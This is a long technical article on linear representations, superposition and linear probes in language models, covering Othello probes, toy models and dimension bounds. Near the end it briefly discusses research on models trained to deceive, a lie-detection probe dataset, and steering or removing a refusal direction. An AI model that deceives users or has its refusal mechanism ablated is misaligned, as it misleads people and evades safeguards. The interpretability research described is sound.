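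The intervention is less impressive than it sounds because it takes place just before the unembedding, where the formula above already guarantees that the log-odds of "queen" against "king" change in proportion to the strength of the added vector. The experiment tests how the model arranges its word vectors and provides little evidence about the computation in earlier layers. Critics have also questioned the finding that unrelated concepts are nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that near-perpendicularity appears practically everywhere, even where it shouldn't. Random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually close to perpendicular anyway, and rescaling by the covariance can also make vectors nearly perpendicular.

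The definitions also require word pairs, but many concepts have no natural opposite. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park et al. extended the definitions to concepts such as "is an animal" and tested the extension on more than 900 concepts in the models Gemma and LLaMA-3.

### A version that can fail

Lee and colleagues argue that nobody can say whether the linear representation hypothesis is true in general. A claim about linearity becomes testable only once someone fixes the model, the location in it, the feature and the data. In their version, a feature is linearly represented at a location if some matrix W and constant vector b make

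W h(x) + b

a good enough estimate of the feature's correct value for input x, where h(x) is the activation at that location. "Good enough" means that the average error over the chosen data stays below a limit set in advance. "GPT-2 small represents sentiment linearly" is too vague to test. One could test the claim that a linear readout at the adjective, in a named layer, misclassifies at most 5% of film reviews from a given collection.

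A second part of the definition concerns use. It requires that a specified change to the representation produces the corresponding change in the output.

This version can be proved wrong, which is hardly true of the weak hypothesis. It also uses "represented" for what Garg and colleagues would call "accessible". The definition requires only that a linear readout work, so the activation (z, z²) would pass even though it isn't a sum of fixed vectors. Linear readability is the more useful property for training a probe, but it doesn't justify methods that assume activations are sums, such as breaking them down into a list of directions.

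### Which changes leave a representation the same

Fixing all four things still leaves another ambiguity. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that the hypothesis is a family of claims that differ in when they treat two representations as the same.

Suppose we double the output of the second neuron in the example and adjust whatever reads it to compensate. Cats still add (1, 0), but happiness now adds (0.6, 1.6). The correct probe vectors become (1, −0.375) and (0, 0.625), which give the same readings as before, but the cosine between the two representation vectors falls from 0.6 to 0.35. The change makes no difference to the claim that a probe can read both concepts, but it matters a great deal to the claim that cats and happiness point in similar directions.

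Yao and colleagues sort claims by which changes of coordinates leave them true. An invertible change of coordinates doesn't affect whether a probe can read a concept, as long as the probe changes to match. Rotations and uniform changes of scale preserve angles, but stretching a single neuron does not. Only rotations and shifts preserve lengths. Different versions of the hypothesis also concern different objects: the displacement between two activations, the weights of a probe, the terms of a sum, or a whole plane or larger subspace.

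A displacement and a set of probe weights are both lists of numbers of the same length, and researchers sometimes use one in place of the other. The example shows why this is risky. When the second neuron's output doubled, the second coordinate of the happiness vector also doubled, but the second coordinate of its probe vector halved. In the original coordinates, adding the cat vector (1, 0) to an activation raises the cat reading by 1 and leaves the happiness reading unchanged. Adding the cat *probe* (1, −0.75) instead raises the cat reading by about 1.56 and lowers the happiness reading by about 0.94.

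A single study can switch between claims. Yao and colleagues give the example of research by Andy Arditi and others on how chatbots refuse requests. Arditi's team estimated one vector for refusal and used it in two ways. They added it to activations, where its length matters, and they removed the part of each activation that lay along it, where only its direction matters. Both interventions worked, and the study presented them as evidence for a single refusal direction, but Yao and colleagues say that the two interventions support different claims.

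In some parts of a transformer, we can't freely choose which claim to make. An attention head compares queries and keys only through their dot products, so stretching a coordinate of every key and shrinking the same coordinate of every query by the same factor changes the cosines between keys but not the head's output. KeyDiff saves memory by using these cosines to decide which tokens to discard. It could therefore discard different tokens in two copies of a model that make identical predictions.

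One objection is that training produces a particular set of weights, so the angles inside it are facts about that model. Yao and colleagues agree, but they want researchers to check that the angles recur in other training runs before drawing broader conclusions. That check seems reasonable for claims about language models in general, though someone who only needs a probe for one model can skip it.

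### Why networks might store concepts this way

The simplest reason to expect linear representations is that the parts of a network read activations with dot products. A neuron in an MLP block is in effect a linear probe followed by a simple nonlinear function, so it can respond to a linearly accessible concept in one step, whereas a concept in a more complicated format would take several. A single matrix multiplication can also give every neuron a different selection of concepts. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) quotes this explanation from earlier research on a network trained on a board game. These arguments suggest that linear storage is convenient, but they don't show that training always leads to it, and a network with many layers left could use them to decode a more complicated format.

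Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, looked for an answer in how language models learn. They assumed that a text settles some yes-or-no concepts about the next word and leaves others open. "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the word is royal but not whether it is male or female. Suppose that in every context that leaves gender open, a model assigns "queen" and "king" the same ratio of probabilities as "woman" and "man". By the formula for log-odds, the differences γ(queen) − γ(king) and γ(woman) − γ(man) then have the same dot product with the activation of every such context. The two differences must therefore be equal, apart from any component perpendicular to all those activations. Pennington and colleagues explained word vectors in a similar way. The condition on the ratios is strict. It holds if concepts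 are independent of one another but often fails in real language.

Jiang and colleagues found a second mechanism that doesn't need the condition. Some contexts do determine gender, and in those contexts one word of each pair should have a probability of zero. Softmax can approach zero but never reach it, so training keeps increasing the log-odds, and the differences between the paired words' vectors keep growing. The direction of these differences depends on the training method. For this kind of problem, gradient descent, the standard method, gradually converges to the direction that separates the two classes of contexts by the widest margin. That direction is the same for every pair, so all the differences become parallel.

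The proof covers a simplified problem with a single concept, in which the contexts' activations stay fixed and only the word vectors change. A second theorem covers the case where both change, provided that they start out perpendicular and equally long. The differences between word vectors then also line up with the difference between the contexts' activations.

In simulations with three to seven concepts, the vectors for changing a given concept had average cosine similarities of at least 0.97 with one another. In LLaMA-2, the average difference between activations for French and Spanish versions of the same sentences aligned more closely with the direction from French to Spanish words than with the directions for unrelated concepts. These cosine similarities were lower than in the simulations.

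Whether a model represents a concept linearly may depend less on how it was trained than on what it has learned to predict. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories about language models, reports a theorem that, under certain conditions, such linear properties hold either in all models that assign the same next-token probabilities as one another or in none of them.

The theories do not explain why some concepts are more linear than others. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied the linearity of relations instead of single concepts. They used 25 relations, such as the one between a musician and the instrument they play. For each relation, they estimated a matrix W and a vector b from eight examples. They then tested whether Ws + b approximates the final-layer activation from which the model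 predicts the object ("trumpet"), where s is a middle-layer activation for the subject ("Miles Davis"). They scored each relation by how often editing the subject's activation with this map made the model name another object, such as "guitar".

The scores correlated strongly (0.82) with how often the subject and object appeared together in the training data, and less strongly with the frequency of the subject (0.66) or the object (0.59) alone. Scores were consistently above 0.9 for relations whose subjects and objects appeared together often enough. The threshold was an average of about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, it made no difference whether a relation passed its threshold early or late in training.

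Models also recall common facts more accurately, but accuracy may not fully explain the link between frequency and linearity. Lee and colleagues mention earlier research in which models had learned the relation between a company and its chief executive well, yet the relation was not very linear. Merullo and colleagues also used measurements of linearity to estimate how often terms appeared in another model's training data. Their estimates were better than those based on the model's accuracy and output probabilities alone. The evidence is a correlation across existing models, so it doesn't prove that frequency causes linearity.

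### From the final layer to the middle

The theorems of Park's and Jiang's teams both concern the last activation before the unembedding. Most probes read earlier layers, which Park and colleagues say they do not address. Lee and colleagues observe that experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle of a network. Probes for sentiment and political views work best there, and probes for places and dates stop improving about halfway through. In a study of six behaviours, including truthfulness and flattery, probing and steering both worked best at layer 15 of 28. But the non-linear representations that Lee and colleagues list come most often from the last layer.

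Part of the mismatch may arise because the theorems and the probes concern different concepts. Park and colleagues' gender direction indicates whether the *next word* is likely to be male or female, whereas a typical probe reads a property of the text so far. After "The king kissed the", the text is about a man, but the next word is more likely to refer to a woman. In a final layer that is very good at predicting the next word, other information is less likely to stay easy to read. This explanation is a conjecture, and Lee and colleagues list the mismatch as an open problem.

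One link between measurement and intervention works at any layer. If v is a concept's direction, adding αv to an activation raises the reading along v by α times the squared length of v. This assumes that the same vector serves for both reading and changing the concept, and it leaves out what happens to other concepts. The argument from dot products also applies to every layer, since every layer takes dot products with its input. These are reasons to expect linear structure in a middle layer, but they don't guarantee it, so researchers have to test each concept.

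### The Othello experiment

A study using the board game Othello shows how much such a test depends on the choice of concept. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes OthelloGPT, a small transformer that learned to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without being given the rules or any description of the board. The researchers trained probes to read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly while non-linear probes, which were small neural networks, did well, so the board looked like a clear exception to the linear representation hypothesis.

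In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same network but changed the labels to show whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). They trained a linear probe on each layer, using up to 3.5 million games, and tested it on 1,000 others.

| Method | Accuracy at the first layer measured | Accuracy at the best layer |
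|---|---|---|
| Guessing the most common state of each square at that point in the game | 61.8% | 61.8% |
| Linear probe: black, white or empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Non-linear probe: black, white or empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear probe: mine, yours or empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

Linear probes on an untrained copy of the network never exceeded 37% accuracy, so they could not reliably read the board state from random activations. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same accuracies for "mine" and "yours". It explains that these labels suit the task because the rules are the same for both colours, so a player needs to know only which discs are their own to find the legal moves.

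The change of labels could make such a difference because a disc's colour depends both on whether it is "mine" or "yours" and on who is about to move. Let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let s be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black when m × s = 1. Suppose the network stores m and s along separate directions. A weighted sum of the activation then contains pm + qs, for some numbers p and q. For black discs this equals p + q or −(p + q), and for white discs p − q or −(p − q). Both pairs average zero, so no threshold can put all the black discs on one side and all the white ones on the other. A non-linear probe can compute the product m × s, which would explain its success. Much of the linear colour probes' 75% may come from empty squares, which have the same label in both schemes.

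Nanda and colleagues also checked that the network uses these directions. They pushed the activations towards "mine" or "yours" for one square and compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The intervention reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, slightly better than the 0.12 of an earlier method based on non-linear probes. Some attention heads attended only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, which also suggests that the network works with "mine" and "yours".

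Lee and colleagues list this experiment among those where linearity is clearest in the intermediate layers. It is weak evidence for that pattern, because accuracy fell only from a peak of 99.6% to 99.5% in the last layer measured.

The Othello result is better evidence that the outcome can depend on how a concept is defined. With the same network, layers and games, "black" fails the test of linearity while "mine" passes. When a linear probe fails, the network may still store a closely related concept linearly, perhaps one more useful for its task than the researcher's. Defenders of the weak hypothesis can therefore easily excuse any failure by proposing another concept. But in the Othello case, the new concept made sense under the rules of the game, and both the probes and the interventions could have shown it to be wrong.

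## Estimating interference: superposition and the number of concepts in one layer

An Othello board has only 64 squares, so even a small network has room for a separate direction for each feature of the board it needs to represent. Language involves far more concepts, perhaps more than a language model has dimensions. If so, a model that stores them all linearly has to use overlapping directions, and a probe for one concept will pick up some of the others. The size of this error depends on how many dimensions the layer has, how many concepts it stores and how many of them are active at once.

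### Why a neuron responds to unrelated concepts

Researchers first ran into the problem when they found polysemantic neurons, such as the one in InceptionV1 that responds to both cats and cars. Barez and colleagues count a neuron as polysemantic only if two distinct concepts each activate it strongly and changing those activations alters the behaviour connected with both.

How surprising this is depends on the layer. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, say that a layer has a *privileged basis* if something in the architecture makes its individual coordinates special. The hidden layer of an MLP block has one, but the residual stream does not. The architecture therefore gives concepts a reason to line up with neurons inside an MLP block. Many neurons still seem to respond to unrelated concepts, although researchers disagreed in 2026 about how hard neurons are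 to interpret.

One possible reason a neuron responds to several concepts is that the concepts' directions are rotated relative to the neuron axes. If one concept adds (0.8, 0.6) to the activation and another adds (−0.6, 0.8), both neurons respond to both concepts. But the two directions are perpendicular, so a probe can read either concept without error.

Another possible cause is redundancy. Some training methods switch off random neurons, and a network that spreads each concept over several neurons loses less when one of them is off. Each neuron then helps store several concepts. Polysemantic neurons may also arise by chance, when two concepts land on the same neuron early in training and stay there. Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lecomte and others in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for every concept.

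The third explanation is a shortage of dimensions. A layer with d dimensions has room for only d perpendicular directions. In *superposition*, it stores more than d concepts by letting their directions overlap, so some neurons have to respond to several concepts.

A polysemantic neuron is therefore weak evidence of superposition. If a layer has no more concepts than dimensions, and no concept's vector is a linear combination of the others, every concept has an exact probe, even if the neurons are polysemantic. Under superposition, there are more concepts than dimensions, so they can't all have exact probes.

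### The toy model

The idea that networks store extra concepts this way is older than 2022, but Elhage and colleagues knew of no unambiguous demonstration. They built one with a very small network. Its input x is a list of m numbers, the strengths of m imaginary concepts. The network compresses the list into d dimensions and then tries to restore it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W is the representation vector of concept i, which also serves as its probe vector, and b is a list of constants, one per concept. The researchers made up the inputs, since nobody has a complete list of a real network's concepts. Each strength was 0 with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Training minimised the weighted squared error

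L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of concept i. (Elhage and colleagues call each xᵢ a feature.)

In one experiment, the network had five concepts of unequal importance to store and only two dimensions. When every concept was always active, the network stored the two most important ones along perpendicular directions and left out the other three. When each concept was inactive 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Larger versions, with 20 concepts in 5 dimensions and 80 concepts in 20 dimensions, behaved similarly.

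The pentagon shows how the ReLU and the constants help. If all five vectors have length 1, each has a dot product of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two. When one concept is active at strength 1, the ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, but the neighbours still read 0.31. Lengthening all the vectors to about 1.2 and setting every constant to −0.45 makes the active concept read 1 and the others read 0. However, these changes also make weak concepts read too low. A concept with a true strength of 0.5 reads only 0.28, and any concept weaker than 0.31 reads 0.

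Without the ReLU, superposition never appeared. The linear version of the network always stored the d most important concepts and nothing else, whatever the sparsity. Elhage and colleagues explain this with a formula for its error, which is roughly

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (wⱼ·wᵢ)²

where wᵢ is column i of W. The first sum shrinks when the network represents more concepts, and the second grows when their directions overlap. In the linear network the second sum always outweighs the gain from an extra concept. With a ReLU, a negative overlap costs nothing as long as only one concept is active, and a negative constant can cancel a small positive overlap.

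**Two concepts in one dimension.** In the smallest case, two concepts share a single number, h. With weights 1 and −1 and no constants, h = x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If only the first concept is active, at strength 0.7, then h = 0.7 and the outputs are 0.7 and 0, which is correct. If only the second is active at that strength, then h = −0.7 and the outputs are 0 and 0.7, which is also correct. If both are active at equal strength, then h = 0 and both outputs are 0, as if neither were active. If their strengths are 0.9 and 0.3, the outputs are 0.6 and 0, so the weaker concept is lost and the stronger one is underestimated.

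Suppose two concepts are each active on 5% of inputs, independently of each other. Both are active on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of inputs, and if they share a dimension, the network makes an error only on those inputs. If it stored just the first concept, it would miss the second on 5% of inputs. When the strength of an active concept is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average squared error is p/3 for leaving out a concept that is active with probability p, and p²/3 for making the two share. At p = 0.05, sharing reduces this error by a factor of 20.

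Networks gain more from superposition when concepts are rarer. Elhage and colleagues varied the sparsity and the importance of the second concept and trained ten networks at each setting. Depending on the setting, the best network left out the second concept, stored it in the same dimension as the first, or used the dimension for it alone. The changes between these arrangements were abrupt.

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) scaled up these tiny experiments in *Emergent phases of superposition*, training the same kind of network on 10,000 equally important concepts, of which 50 were active on average. When the network was narrow, the concepts split into two groups even though they were all alike. One group had vectors of ordinary length, and the other had vectors close to zero, which means the network did not represent those concepts. As the number of dimensions increased, the first group grew until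 it included every concept. The number of represented concepts always exceeded the number of dimensions, so the network used superposition throughout.

The number of dimensions at which every concept gets a vector grows in proportion to

E log(m/E)

where E is the average number of active concepts. The reasoning resembles that for two concepts. Leaving a concept out costs the same however wide the network is, while the interference from including it falls as the width grows. At the critical width the two costs are about equal. When some concepts are more frequent than others, the rare ones are the last to get a vector. Frequent concepts also take up more of the available dimensions and suffer less interference.

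A probe on a real network could therefore fail either because interference from other concepts makes the concept unreadable or because the network never stored it.

### What each active concept adds to a reading

To estimate interference in a real layer, we can return to the notation of Garg, Kleinberg and Peng. Let concept j have strength zⱼ and representation vector aⱼ, and let bᵢ be the probe vector for concept i (not the constant b of the toy model). The activation is the sum of all zⱼaⱼ, so the reading of concept i is

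ẑᵢ = bᵢ · Σⱼ zⱼaⱼ = Σⱼ zⱼ (bᵢ·aⱼ)

Separating the concept's own term from the rest gives

ẑᵢ = zᵢ (bᵢ·aᵢ) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ zⱼ (bᵢ·aⱼ)

The reading is exact if bᵢ·aᵢ is 1 and the second sum, the interference, is zero. Only active concepts contribute to the interference, and each contributes its strength multiplied by the dot product of its representation vector with the probe.

The formula does not include the dot product of two representation vectors, aᵢ·aⱼ. Representation vectors may therefore overlap, as those for cats and happiness did, as long as each probe is nearly perpendicular to the other concepts' representation vectors.

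However, a probe in d dimensions can be exactly perpendicular to at most d − 1 independent vectors and still respond to its own concept. If there are many more concepts than dimensions, it has to respond to some of the other concepts. Suppose that m representation vectors of length 1 are spread evenly over all directions, an arrangement called a tight frame. For any probe b, the squares of its dot products with all m vectors then add up to (m/d)|b|². A probe that has a dot product of 1 with its own concept's vector must have a length of at least 1, so the squares for the other concepts add up to at least m/d − 1. For large m, the average per concept is therefore at least about 1/d for any such probe.

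### How many dimensions are enough

If every concept were active all the time, interference would make it impossible to recover the concepts from the activation. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate why with colours. They store red, green and blue in two dimensions as (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A dark red, with red alone at strength 1/3, produces the activation (1/3, 0). A salmon pink, with red at 1 and green and blue both at 2/3, produces the same activation, so no method can distinguish the two colours using the activation alone. But if at most two of the three colours may be active, salmon is ruled out and each activation corresponds to only one colour.

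Suppose at most k of the m concepts are active at once. The number of dimensions the layer needs then depends on how we read the activation and how often we allow that method to fail.

If any decoding method is allowed, including nonlinear ones, a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k) is enough. This is a classical result from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover mostly-zero lists of numbers from a few measurements. The decoder finds the list of concept strengths that would produce the observed activation and has the smallest sum of absolute values. With suitable representation vectors, this recovers every possible combination of k concepts exactly. Guo and colleagues' critical width has almost the same formula.

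**Linear probes in the worst case.** A probe can't search through lists. It computes one weighted sum, and Garg and colleagues proved that this makes a large difference. If the readings must be accurate for every possible set of k active concepts, a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough, and no arrangement of representation and probe vectors can do with fewer than some multiple of

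(k² / log k) log(m/k)

The first half of the proof uses each representation vector as its own probe and requires that no two vectors overlap by more than ε/k, where ε is the largest acceptable error. Even if the errors from all k active concepts add up, the total is then at most k × ε/k = ε. To show that such vectors exist, the proof chooses each entry at random from 1/√d and −1/√d. The chance that a given pair overlaps by more than μ = ε/k is at most 2e^(−dμ²/2). There are about m²/2 pairs, so the chance that any pair exceeds the limit is at most m²e^(−dμ²/2). Once d is large enough to make this less than 1, a suitable set of vectors must exist.

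The number of concepts can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. By this argument, 4,096 dimensions have room for almost 9 million directions with overlaps below 1/8, and doubling the dimensions squares that number.

The other half of the proof shows that choosing better vectors would not help much. Accurate readings require the matrix BᵀA, which contains every dot product bᵢ·aⱼ, to be close to the identity matrix. But BᵀA has rank at most d, while the identity has rank m. Noga Alon proved that a low-rank matrix with ones on its diagonal must have a large entry off the diagonal. Garg and colleagues applied this to every group of about m/4k concepts and concluded that each group contains a pair that interferes. A counting argument then shows that some concept has at least 2k strong interferers. At least half of these shift its reading in the same direction, and a text in which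 exactly k of that half are active makes the error in the reading too large.

The bound also holds when each concept is either present or absent and each probe has its own threshold. Adding a constant and a ReLU to every probe doesn't avoid the bound. If the output is positive exactly when the concept is present, the weighted sum inside the ReLU must be higher for every text with the concept than for any text without it, so a threshold on that sum would work too. The ReLU mattered in the toy model because it set small errors to zero, and a threshold does the same for a probe that only has to detect whether a concept is present.

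If the active concepts' directions are random, about half of the errors they add to a linear probe's reading are positive and half negative, so they mostly cancel. The sum of k random errors of size 1/√d is typically about √(k/d). In the unlikely worst case, where all the errors have the same sign, it is k/√d. So d must grow in proportion to k to keep the typical error small, and in proportion to k² to keep the worst-case error small.

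Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, turned this into a precise bound. If the activation contains no noise apart from interference, all m readings are within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ as long as

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

so a number of dimensions proportional to k log m is enough. Vompa also simulated the problem with up to 24 active concepts, 4,096 concepts in total and 512 dimensions, running 40,000 trials for each combination. A slightly sharper version of the formula came close to the observed failure rates when failures were rare.

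The guarantee applies to a set of active concepts chosen before the random directions are drawn, but a trained network has fixed directions and processes many different texts. Ivanitskiy and colleagues cover this second case by fixing the representation vectors, requiring them to be spread out evenly with small overlaps, and activating concepts at random. A threshold then finds the right set of concepts with high probability for up to about d/log m active concepts. For random Gaussian vectors, they could guarantee success on every possible set of concepts only up to about √(d/log m) active concepts. Solving for d with k active concepts again gives k log m and k² log m.

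| How one reads the activation | When it has to work | Dimensions, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the smallest total strength | Every set of k concepts | k log(m/k) is enough |
| Linear probes | Every set of k concepts | k² log m is enough, and at least (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary |
| Linear probes, random directions | A typical set of k concepts | k log m is enough |

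### A million concepts in 4,096 dimensions

Suppose a layer has 4,096 dimensions and stores a million concepts. Each concept's representation vector has length 1, points in a random direction, and also serves as the probe for that concept.

The typical overlap between two random directions is 1/√4,096 = 1/64, or about 0.016. If 20 concepts are active at strength 1, the typical interference in the reading of another concept is

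√(20/4,096) ≈ 0.07

The reading is about 1 for an active concept and about 0 for an inactive one, give or take 0.07 in both cases. Some of the million readings will be further off by chance, but the largest error should be about 0.34, so a threshold of 0.5 separates the 20 active concepts from the 999,980 inactive ones.

Vompa's bound gives the limit. With an error tolerance of ε = 0.5 and a failure rate of δ = 0.01, each active concept requires

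(2/0.25) × ln(2,000,000/0.01) = 8 × 19.1 ≈ 153 dimensions

so 4,096 dimensions are enough for 26 active concepts. At 20, the same bound puts the chance of any reading being off by 0.5 or more at under 1 in 60,000.

A guarantee for *every* set of 20 is much more expensive. To be sure of an error below 0.5, we could keep every overlap below 0.5/20 = 0.025. For random vectors to achieve this with 99% probability, Garg and colleagues' formula requires

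(2/0.025²) × (2 ln 1,000,000 − ln 0.01) = 3,200 × 32.2 ≈ 103,000 dimensions

or 25 times as many as the layer has. If it is enough that a suitable set of vectors exists, even if a random draw might miss it, the figure falls to about 88,000. Neither number is a strict minimum, since each comes from a method that is sufficient but may be wasteful. In 4,096 dimensions, the formula with 99% probability covers only three active concepts and just misses four.

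Cautious proofs explain only part of the gap between 26 and 3. With a million random directions, the 20 that overlap most with any given concept's direction have overlaps of about 0.07 each. If those 20 concepts are all active and the given concept is absent, its reading still comes to about 1.35, which its probe would classify as present with high confidence. A random set of 20 is very unlikely to cause this error, because such sets are a tiny fraction of the roughly 4 × 10¹⁰¹ possible ones.

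All these figures rest on assumptions that a real network may not satisfy. Its directions are learned rather than random. Its concepts vary in strength and frequency, and a concept at strength 0.1 would be hard to distinguish from interference of 0.07. Most importantly, the concepts in a text are not a random selection.

### Concepts that occur together

Related concepts often appear together in real text. A document about Christmas, for example, is likely to mention December, presents and snow. If related concepts also have similar directions, sets of active concepts whose overlaps add up instead of cancelling may be fairly common. Suppose that 20 active concepts each have an overlap of 0.05 with the representation vector of an absent concept. If that vector is used as the probe, the absent concept gets a reading of 20 × 0.05 = 1, the same as if it were present and there were no interference.

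This kind of interference can also be helpful. In a 2026 paper, Lucas Prieto and colleagues studied how correlations between concepts shape superposition. As Vompa summarises it, concepts such as "Christmas" and "December" can occupy similar directions, and the resulting interference makes them easier to decode. When December is active, it raises the reading of Christmas, which is often present too.

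The guess is wrong when the usual association doesn't hold. Vompa's example is "Christmas in July", which a network can represent correctly only if it keeps the two concepts separate from their usual companions. A probe might score well on ordinary text and still fail on the unusual combinations that someone wants to detect. So correlation can make average performance better than the random-direction estimate suggests, but it also makes that estimate a poor guide to performance on the exceptions.

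### Is there superposition in real language models?

Training produced superposition in the toy model, but Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how much of what they had seen would carry over to real networks.

The best measurements concern the last step of a language model, where each token in the vocabulary has its own vector. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) treated each token as a concept. They examined the unembedding matrices of four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. After scaling the token vectors to length 1, they found that the average squared overlap between them fell roughly in proportion to 1/d, as it would for random directions.

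They also measured how the models' prediction error depends on their width, d. In toy models with strong superposition, the error fell in proportion to 1/d for a wide range of concept frequencies. When they suppressed superposition with a training penalty, the rate at which the error fell depended on those frequencies. It should fall very slowly for frequencies like those of tokens in ordinary text, which are roughly inversely proportional to a token's rank. In the real models, the part of the error that depends on size fell as 1/d^0.91 (±0.04 in the exponent), which is much closer to the prediction for strong superposition.

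This is good evidence about token vectors, but they are a special case. A vocabulary of more than 50,000 tokens can't fit into a few thousand dimensions without overlap, so the unembedding matrix is in superposition by design. It doesn't follow that a middle layer stores more concepts like "French" or "positive sentiment" than it has dimensions. The relation between width and error is also indirect evidence, because wider models usually have more layers, and Liu and colleagues say they don't know how the error from processing in those layers depends on depth.

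Guo and colleagues also cite evidence from an April 2026 study in which Nilesh Sarkar and Dawar Jyoti Deka trained narrow models to imitate a larger one. Below a critical width, the narrow models' error stopped improving, which Sarkar and Deka attributed to concepts that no longer fitted. The critical width followed the formula E log(m/E), which matches the toy model well, but Guo and colleagues have not yet tested their own predictions on the internal concepts of a language model.

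Researchers have also used sparse autoencoders to extract millions of directions, many of them easy to interpret, from layers with only thousands of dimensions. But they choose how many directions to extract, so that number is not a direct count of concepts. Barez and colleagues point out that these methods can find interpretable directions even where there is no superposition. They conclude that superposition in large language models "remains a hypothesis, not an established fact".

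The basic difficulty is counting the concepts. In the toy model, Elhage and colleagues could calculate the number of dimensions per concept by dividing the number of dimensions by the sum of the squared entries of W. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses the inverse of this measure as a baseline, because no other measure based on weights was available. Both measures require W, and for a middle layer of a real model nobody knows W, or even how many columns it should have. Superposition of concepts in middle layers is likely, given how much a language model has learned and how few dimensions it has, but nobody has measured its extent.

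### What superposition changes for a probe

Superposition increases the number of concepts available for a probe to read, but it does not explain why probes work. If a layer had a perpendicular direction for every concept, a probe could read each of them exactly, and overlap can only make this harder. Probes can cope with the resulting interference when the activation is a sum of fixed vectors and few of the terms are large at the same time, but superposition does not guarantee either condition.

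A researcher with one probe has an easier task than the bounds suggest. Vompa's formula includes the factor ln(2m/δ) because it requires all million readings to be right at once. For a single reading, the chance of an error of ε or more is at most 2e^(−dε²/2k). With 4,096 dimensions, a tolerance of 0.5 and a failure rate of 1%, this allows 96 active concepts instead of 26, regardless of the total number of concepts. The next layer also needs fewer good readings, since it has a limited number of neurons and each computes only one weighted sum.

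The calculation assumes that the probe vector equals the representation vector. A fitted probe can do better by reducing interference from the concepts that are active most often. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, for example, it could be exactly perpendicular to the 2,048 most frequent ones. That would leave 2,048 dimensions for distinguishing its own concept from the rest, so the typical interference from each rare concept would rise from 1/64 to about 1/45. Total interference would still fall if the frequent concepts had caused most of it.

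A probe can learn not to respond to a concept only if its training examples include that concept both with and without the one it is meant to detect. Suppose Christmas and December have representation vectors of length 1 with an overlap of 0.3, and in the training data every text about Christmas is set in December and no other text is. The data then fit both concepts equally well. A probe that points along the sum of the two vectors, scaled to read 1 when both concepts are present, reads 0.5 for either Christmas in July or an ordinary day in December.

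## Training a linear probe and testing what it measures

Training a linear probe takes five steps: defining the concept and labelling examples, choosing a layer and a token, fitting the weights (usually the easy part), setting a threshold, and testing the probe on new examples, including some unlike the training set. If Christmas and December always occurred together in the training texts, the two concepts would be hard to separate. Few concepts are that closely linked, but even a partial correlation can mislead a probe.

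### Where the labels come from

In the simplest case, experts label each example by hand. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe how Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Cybersecurity specialists sorted the short prompts into attacks and harmless questions.

Lying is harder to label, because a false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it to be false. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, point out that a model trained to say the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may have learned the words as a reflex. They surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive and found limited evidence that the models believed their supposed lies to be false.

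Labels can also be wrong because the answer key contains errors. One existing test counts a model as possibly lying if it answers a question about hazardous knowledge correctly under harmless phrasings but incorrectly under a harmful one. Cooney and colleagues had a language model check the questions. It flagged 20% as having a wrong answer in the key, and their own spot checks found a similar rate.

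*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) largely avoids the question of belief by training on statements that contradict something earlier in the same conversation, such as the result of a web search. Its dataset has 163,016 transcripts, with an estimated 0.74% of the labels wrong. Many of the examples come in sets of four. The assistant answers a question honestly or deceptively, then says yes or no when the user asks something like "Did you answer accurately?" "Yes" is a lie after a deceptive answer, and "no" is a lie after an honest one. Neither the word nor the honesty of the first answer is enough to predict the label, and, as with the colours of Othello discs, no weighted sum of the two is either. A linear probe can therefore succeed on these examples only if the network has already combined them.

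### Choosing a layer and a token

Researchers usually try several layers and keep the one that works best on validation examples, which they set aside from training. They often measure success by *AUROC*, the probability that the probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. AUROC is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0.5 for guessing, and near 0 when the probe ranks the examples backwards.

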